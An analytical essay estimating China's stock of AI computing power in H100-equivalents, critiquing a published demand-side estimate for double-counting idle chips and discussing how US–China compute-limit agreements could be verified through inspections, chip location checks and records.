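The H20 row is a fair correction for running models, but only if American chips are also measured by inference performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer hardware therefore seems to rate even higher on an inference-based measure than in H100e, and the United States has most of the newest hardware.

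### The demand-side estimate

The day after Aqib Zakaria's count of chips, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by Nick Corvino, who started from the work that Chinese chips do. The two did not compare numbers until both had finished. Corvino's method has four steps:

1. Running finished models keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
2. Chips installed for this work are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
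3. Training needs another 128,000 H100e, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
4. Only 20% of all China's chips are in use at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million H100e.

The largest item in the first step is business customers, at 50,000 H100e. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organizations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so processing them would take about 41,000 H100e. Corvino then adds a guess for OpenAI's American rivals and assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. Corvino assigns another 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial uses, and trusts this number least.

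The processing speed is also uncertain. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's figures for DeepSeek's Huawei chips imply 11 million to 25 million tokens an hour for each H100e, at least 13 times Corvino's rate of 0.8 million. DeepSeek designs its models to be cheap to run, so its speed wouldn't apply to every model. Corvino also doesn't use the same speed throughout. At 0.8 million tokens an hour, the estimate's 300 million casual users would need about 15,600 H100e, but Corvino gives them only 1,000.

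For training, Corvino starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and raises the figure by half, because Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate their compute. Corvino adds up the likely work of 20 laboratories and state-linked developers, along with video, image and self-driving models and research, and gets 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino assumes that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization. Each chip then provides 2,336 hours a year, so the work needs 128,000 chips.

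The fourth step matters most, because dividing by 20% multiplies everything before it by five. Corvino bases the 20% on conversations and on the range of 10 to 30% that other people propose. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Corvino's figure of roughly 186,000 H100e per percentage point is an average across the whole range. Going from 20% to 19% adds about 147,000, while going from 11% to 10% adds more than 500,000.

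#### Counting idle chips twice

Corvino counts some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has bought that is "doing anything at a given moment", so the number divided by 20% should include only chips at work. But the 558,000 that Corvino divides already includes idle chips. The 55% allows for inference chips waiting for requests, and the four-month assumption allows for training chips waiting between runs. Corvino then lists idle training hardware again as a reason the 20% is so low.

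ChinaTalk does not publish a corrected figure, but its inputs are enough to calculate one. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the training work keeps an average of 34,000 H100e busy:

- **Average in use:** 237,000 + (298,000,000 ÷ 8,760) ≈ 271,000 H100e
- **Implied total:** 271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

This is half of the published result. With Corvino's range of 10 to 30%, the total runs from 2.7 million down to 900,000.

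The method can be read more generously. Part of the 55% allowance covers chips waiting for data from memory, and these could count as "doing something". If all 431,000 inference chips count as active all year and the training chips for a third of the year, the average in use is about 474,000 and the total is 2.4 million H100e. But this reading ignores the quiet hours overnight, which Corvino gives as one reason for the 55%.

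If we keep the 2.8 million figure instead, only 9.7% of the chips would be at work on average, just below the bottom of Corvino's own range. That could be true if China has a huge number of chips in crates or half-built data centers, but it isn't Corvino's central assumption.

#### What this does to the agreement

ChinaTalk suggests that the two estimates are probably on the right track because they agree so closely. Without the double count they don't agree, because the other estimate is then 1.4 million H100e, which is half of Zakaria's total and below the bottom of Zakaria's range. The wider ranges still overlap between about 1.8 million and 2.7 million H100e, so the methods don't contradict each other, but they provide very little support for 2.8 million in particular.

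The lower figure isn't good evidence that China has only 1.4 million H100e either. Corvino may have missed whole categories of work, as the article says, and the utilization rate is a guess. The rate also describes chips China has bought, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Companies are less likely to leave rented chips idle because they pay by the hour or under a fixed contract.

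Demand is an even weaker guide to the future. Corvino calculates that if the use of AI models in China grew fivefold during 2026, the country would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, assuming utilization stays at 20%. But by Corvino's own figures for chips at work, the existing 2.8 million H100e could handle five times the inference at an average utilization of 43%.

### The official total as a test

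China's official figure for the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at dense ratings, is a better check on the supply-side count because it comes from data-center operators. It appears to leave out chips rented abroad, so it should be compared with the first three parts of ChinaTalk's estimate rather than its total of 2.8 million.

Those three parts add up to 1.82 million H100e, or 1.36 million without smuggled chips. The official total is between these two figures, as we would expect if operators register some of their smuggled chips and hide the rest.

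The match is encouraging but could be luck. Discounting the official total for sparse ratings and unsuitable chips could cut it to about 960,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's count would then look much too high, unless many operators had failed to register. The test is good evidence against a hidden stock of many millions of chips in registered data centers, but it can't distinguish 1.4 million from 1.8 million.

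### Why the published shares differ

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%. The highest comes from *Why America Wins*, an article by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimated that the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It noted that a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers had found a similar split.

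| Source | China's share | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | just over 5% | End of 2025 | Legal Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei's |
| Official total | about 8% | End of 2025 | Registered AI capacity in China, at 16-bit precision |
| Epoch AI, by customs records | about 10% | Since 2022, published October 2026 | Chips that ended up in China, including its own |
| ChinaTalk | about 14% | Spring 2026 | Chips in China and chips rented abroad |
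| AI Futures Project | about 15% | 2024 | Advanced chips suitable for AI |

The official share is the 1.6 million H100s divided by Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e. ChinaTalk describes its own figure as more than an eighth.

Most of the disagreement disappears when the missing groups of chips go back in. Epoch AI's ownership count consists of about 400,000 H100e of official Nvidia chips, 22,000 from AMD and 710,000 from Huawei. Adding ChinaTalk's figures for the rest gives:

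| Chips included | Running total, H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia and AMD chips, and Huawei's | 1.13 million | 5.7% |
| Plus smaller Chinese designers | 1.34 million | 6.7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.79 million | 8.9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.81 million | 14.1% |

The third row, like the customs estimate, counts chips in China, and the two shares are close. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure, the third row would be exactly 10%. This agreement is partly a coincidence, because customs records miss some smuggled chips. Juniewicz also worked on both of Epoch AI's estimates.

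The 15% figure differs mainly because it is older. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which implies roughly 6 million H100e at the end of 2024. By then, China had about 690,000 H100e from legal imports, Huawei and smuggling, or 11% of the world's stock, not counting rented chips or those from smaller designers. The AI Futures Project expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027, but American companies have since bought chips much faster than Chinese companies have.

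Another problem is that surveys of AI supercomputers can understate China's share even when every entry is correct. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on large clusters as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems. It also leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters because so little information is available.

Both numbers in a share also have to be from the same date. Growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, the world's 20 million H100e would reach roughly 46 million to 60 million by the end of November 2026. Dividing ChinaTalk's spring figure by that total would give China a share of only 5 or 6%, and the drop would not reflect what China had bought in the meantime.

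### How much of the total is smuggled or rented

In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and rented chips "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". ChinaTalk's medians give 52%. Using King's lower count of rentals reduces this to 45%, or 49% if Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate is also used. "Almost half" is a reasonable summary, though all these estimates share many sources.

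The share of smuggled and rented chips could easily have changed during 2026. If Huawei made about 730,000 H100e in the first ten months of the year, in line with Epoch AI's forecast, and nothing else changed, smuggled and rented chips would have fallen to about 41% of ChinaTalk's total. For them to still make up almost half in November, Chinese companies would need to have gained roughly another half a million H100e through smuggling and rentals. This is plausible because renting stayed legal until November 19, but nobody has counted these additional chips.

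Epoch AI says that its median for smuggling would be "roughly a third" of China's compute, while ChinaTalk's figure is 16%. Part of the gap arises because ChinaTalk includes rented chips in its total and Epoch AI does not. Smuggled chips are 25% of the chips ChinaTalk counts inside China.

### The error in the American total

The American total is more certain in percentage terms, but it is so large that a modest error can exceed China's whole stock of legal chips. The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world total, or roughly 14 million H100e. A 10% error in their holdings would be 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's total for China.

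Errors of this size have occurred. The gap between Epoch AI's sales model and Nvidia's sales slide was about 1.15 million H100e for Blackwells, or 850,000 after subtracting the model's surplus of Hoppers. Even Nvidia's own statement isn't exact. Huang put Hopper sales outside China at 4 million chips and $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would be 5 million chips at that price.

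The other big American uncertainties are similar in size. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100e wide. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately, some of them American. That quarter must be at least 2.5 million H100e. At the end of 2025 Nvidia also had $21 billion of inventory that isn't counted in anyone's total.

Even with these errors, the American figure is less doubtful than the Chinese one. ChinaTalk's interval runs from 37% below its central estimate to 69% above it, while the errors in the model of Nvidia's sales were 8% and 15%. But if an analyst subtracts China's total from the American one, a large part of the error in the result will probably come from the American figure.

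### Whether China could be ahead

No plausible estimate puts China ahead of the United States. The highest Chinese total comes from taking the top of every range, with Epoch AI's upper bound for smuggling:

570,000 + 1,100,000 + 1,600,000 + 1,800,000 ≈ 5.1 million H100e

Even if the five hyperscalers had 20% less computing power than Epoch AI estimates, and every chip China rents came out of their total, they would still have about 9.5 million H100e, nearly twice as much as China. That excludes CoreWeave, xAI and all other American owners. The gap has probably widened since. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about 70% of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use that spring.

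Only one published number, King's unrealistic ceiling of 9 million H100e for rentals, could put China ahead of the United States. Adding it to the top of the other ranges would give Chinese companies over 12 million of the world's 20 million H100e.

China's computing power is much closer to that of a single American laboratory. The AI Futures Project argues that progress depends on how much compute one project can use, and imagines China putting two-thirds of its chips into a national effort. Two-thirds of the chips that ChinaTalk counts inside China would be 1.2 million H100e (range about 770,000 to 2 million). Epoch AI estimates 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. China could therefore be level with a leading American laboratory or well behind it, depending on which end of the range is right. In practice, a national project would struggle to combine old Nvidia chips, several Huawei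 models and hundreds of separate sites.

### Policy questions that need a better number

The value of stricter enforcement depends heavily on how much Chinese compute is hidden. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Rhodium estimates that the American lead in 2027 would be sixfold without tighter controls, and twelvefold with strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access and an end to H200 licenses.

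Doubling the lead in this way means halving China's compute, which fits Grunewald's estimate that almost half is smuggled or rented. If these measures removed only a quarter of China's compute, the lead would rise from sixfold to eightfold. ChinaTalk's range for China, 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, is too wide to show such a difference. With 15 million H100e in the United States, that range puts the present lead between about threefold and eightfold.

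By 2030, China's domestic production matters more. With strict enforcement, Rhodium expects a 17-fold American lead if China's chipmakers expand slowly and a fivefold lead if they do well. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American hyperscalers, it expects the lead to be fivefold in the first case and threefold in the second. An official choosing between these policies therefore needs good estimates of both Chinese chip output and smuggling.

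Decisions about H200 sales depend on how many chips are already in China. IFP estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow sales of up to a million H200s. That would increase the stock in China by 55% if ChinaTalk's median estimate is right, by 87% if the low end of its range is right, and by 33% if the high end is right. The United States would keep its lead in each case, but the benefit to Chinese developers would vary widely.

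The same is true of proposals to check where chips are after they are sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which it equates to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. On the same basis, Epoch AI's interval of 211,000 to 1.09 million chips is equivalent to between half a supercomputer and nearly five. Location checks would be easier to justify if the true number were near the top of that range, and their results would help show which end it is closer to.

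## Does greater openness put the United States at a disadvantage?

An analyst in Beijing can read Amazon's quarterly accounts, look up the permits for its backup generators and buy a satellite photograph of its campus in Indiana. Analysts in Washington depend mostly on leaks for the same information about ByteDance. If the two countries ever agreed to limit their computing power, outsiders could therefore catch an American breach much more easily than a Chinese one.

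### The argument from unequal visibility

Suppose each country promised to limit its compute to a fixed amount. The US government could exceed the limit secretly only if executives lied in their accounts, suppliers hid revenue, and neighbors failed to notice a new power plant, though people in Memphis did notice xAI's turbines. China's government would need much less help, because ByteDance and Huawei publish very little about their chips. ChinaTalk's range is so wide that China could have 2 million H100e more than the central estimate without contradicting the public record.

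Writers on US–China agreements more often make a related argument about cheating. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States would enforce an AI treaty through its own laws, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. Dodge and Hochberg cite German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements. They would prefer the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and expertise unilaterally. Yang (2025) comes closer to the argument from visibility by describing an "asymmetry in verifiability" that hurts the United States, but Yang is discussing that year's trade truce, not AI.

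A country can break an agreement even when others can see it doing so. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew about Germany's breaches but lacked the will to respond, so better records would not have helped. They also claim, in a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, that computing time, model weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". That claim is too strong for computing time, because inspectors can count the chips that provide it. Their preferred policy would also require the United States to find out where its chips are and who rents them, which is much of the work of verifying an agreement.

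### Records of foreign sales

One reply is that China's best chips come from foreign companies that keep records. This works well for legal imports, but they make up only 16% of ChinaTalk's total. Even a recorded sale can mislead if the customer is a front. Huawei obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC through another company, and TSMC presumably recorded every wafer under that company's name. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these dies provided as much computing power as about 1 million H100s.

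The reply will also get weaker as Chinese chips replace imports. In 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, began running part of a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*, which relies on one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, a full gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. So the site is probably far from full, but no foreign sales record could confirm this.

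Beijing is also drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. But Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least a few years. Sales records should therefore remain useful for a while, though for a shrinking share of China's chips.

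### The difficulty of hiding a large site

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, published in November 2025, gives physical reasons why a gigawatt site is hard to hide. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, and removing that heat requires large outdoor cooling equipment. Construction also takes thousands of people from many organizations. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 workers in July 2025 and covers more land than 450 soccer fields. For these reasons, Epoch AI considers the secret Manhattan Project a poor comparison for AI development.

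Small sites are much easier to hide, especially in converted factories that already have large power connections. At Horinger's efficiency, about a hundred 20-megawatt sites could hold a million H100e. Together they would draw roughly 2.5 to 2.9 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. That is about 0.2% of China's electricity supply, so the sites wouldn't stand out in national power statistics.

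Scattering the chips would make them less useful for one large training run. Companies prefer a single site partly because connecting several creates more points of failure. Epoch AI expected companies to keep training at single sites until at least late 2027, but wasn't sure, because spreading a run across sites lets a company use spare power in several places. A government that wanted secrecy might accept the extra cost and trouble.

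Rented chips are hard to assign to a country even when the buildings that house them are easy to see. An agreement that counted chips by location would exclude from China's total the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can rent abroad. Counting by owner could assign some of those chips to the United States, and counting by user would require information from cloud companies that neither the American nor the Chinese public now has.

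### American secrecy and government intelligence

The United States is open mostly about how much computing power it has. Permits rarely show who uses a site's chips, and much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside companies, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A Chinese official can estimate how many chips Google has, but not how many it is using to train its next model.

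This would help the United States keep a secret under a limit on training runs, but not under a limit on total chips. So the argument that greater openness puts the United States at a disadvantage is strongest for a limit on total chips and much weaker for rules on how each side uses its chips.

Governments may also know more than the public. ChinaTalk hopes that Washington has a credible secret estimate, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist were still urging the US government to make export-control enforcement a top intelligence priority and set up a joint team to analyze smuggling. More than a year later, officials were only starting to map where Chinese companies rent chips. Spies and intercepted messages could reveal a hidden site that photographs would miss, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements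 on AI* that other countries would find such evidence hard to check. A good secret estimate might therefore convince Washington, but no one else, that China was cheating.

### How large a hidden stock would have to be

To match the five American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, Chinese companies would have needed about 11 million H100e on top of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million. The highest plausible total is about 5.1 million, only 2.3 million above ChinaTalk's figure. A larger hidden stock would have to come from smuggling or secret domestic production. Smuggled Nvidia chips are already counted in worldwide sales under other owners' names, so smuggling 11 million H100e would leave those owners with far fewer chips than recorded. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit secret production in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic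 supply of usable HBM in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

A much smaller stock could matter under an agreement, depending on the limit:

- **An equal cap of 5 million H100e:** The hyperscalers would have to give up nearly two-thirds of their end-of-2025 compute. China could add about 2 million H100e before reaching the cap, so it would have no reason to hide any chips yet. The cap would bind the United States more tightly because it has more chips, not because they are easier to see.
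- **An equal cap of 2.8 million H100e:** A hidden 2 million would put China about 70% over the limit, so visibility would matter a great deal. But the hyperscalers would have to give up 80% of their compute, which no American government is likely to accept.
- **A limit on training runs:** xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100e. Hiding that much would take less than 4% of China's total and about 210 megawatts, which is well within the uncertainty of every estimate.

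The last case is the most worrying for the United States. RAND argues that a country with less compute can still build competitive models by giving enough of it to a few important projects, and a secret project could benefit in the same way. But the amount needed to stay at the frontier is rising fast. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that in two years the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100e. Matching that would take almost all the Chinese compute that ChinaTalk counted in spring 2026, including the rented chips. China could therefore use hidden compute to exceed a low limit on training runs much more easily than to catch up with the leading American companies.

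### Measures that would narrow the gap

The United States could learn more about American chips abroad without any agreement. Grunewald and Fist recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security use its existing powers to require notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. They also want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip isn't in China. In a common version of this idea, the chip responds to a coded message from a trusted server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server, given the speed of signals in fiber-optic cable. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network might be congested.

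China's own chips would require its cooperation. The options differ a lot in what they would reveal:

| Measure | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer reports | The declared owner and country of American chips abroad | Chinese-made chips and false reports |
| Location checks | Which American chips can't prove they are outside China | Chinese-made chips, and who uses any chip |
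| Declarations | Each government's own list of chips and sites | Anything a government leaves out |
| Inspections | Whether a declared site has the listed chips | Undeclared sites |
| Monitoring devices | Whether the chips do the declared work | Undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Possibly undeclared sites | Schemes with few, loyal participants |

Inspections could start soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. If inspectors also had production and trade records, they could look for missing chips:

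missing chips = chips made + imports − exports − scrapped chips − chips counted at declared sites

Huawei's production records would matter most here because outsiders know so little about its production. A calculation based on such records could reveal a hidden stock of chips without anyone finding the building that holds them, but only if the records included smuggled imports and had not been falsified.

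Baker and colleagues separate checks on declared computing from the search for undeclared computing. A country that wanted to cheat would choose whichever was easier to get away with. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. A careful cheater would use a hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught, however well inspectors monitored the declared ones.

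One proposal has six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. These percentages are illustrative, and the real chances would be linked, because a government that could silence whistleblowers could probably also coach the people whom inspectors interviewed.

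The methods that depend on people need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to be easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years with a serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data center that both sides trust to analyze the results without exposing secrets.

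### China's likely objections

Washington would probably learn more about capacity from reciprocal inspections than Beijing would, because China can already read American filings and permits. China would give up secrecy, one of the few advantages the weaker side has. Its declarations could also expose it to punishment. If inspectors found smuggled Nvidia chips, American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the suppliers. Washington could use a count of Huawei's chips to decide which shortages to make worse with new export controls. China might therefore ask for an amnesty on smuggled chips, or for limits on how the United States could use what it learned.

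Beijing has shown little interest in a limit so far. In September 2026, its foreign ministry dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That month's summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government agreed to slow down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. For this reason, an equal cap might appeal to Beijing, but a freeze at current levels would not.

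Distrust of American motives is another obstacle. The article *MAD problem* reports that some people in China see requests for safety data as a trick to obtain technical secrets. It also says that at talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials reportedly refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. Still, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, explore ways to check shared safety commitments. The Institute for Progress recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures.

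### American companies' concerns

American laboratories have more to lose from close monitoring of how they use their chips. A device that recorded the data passing between chips could expose model weights, training methods and customers' information. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that even summary compliance reports, if repeated, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store them and analyze them later with better AI. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips running for months, which would spare small companies but not the laboratories with the most valuable secrets.

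Daley expects these concerns to reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads each side to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

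An AI agreement could fail in the same way and cover only what satellites can detect. That would be the worst outcome for the United States on this issue, because very few of the largest known sites are Chinese.
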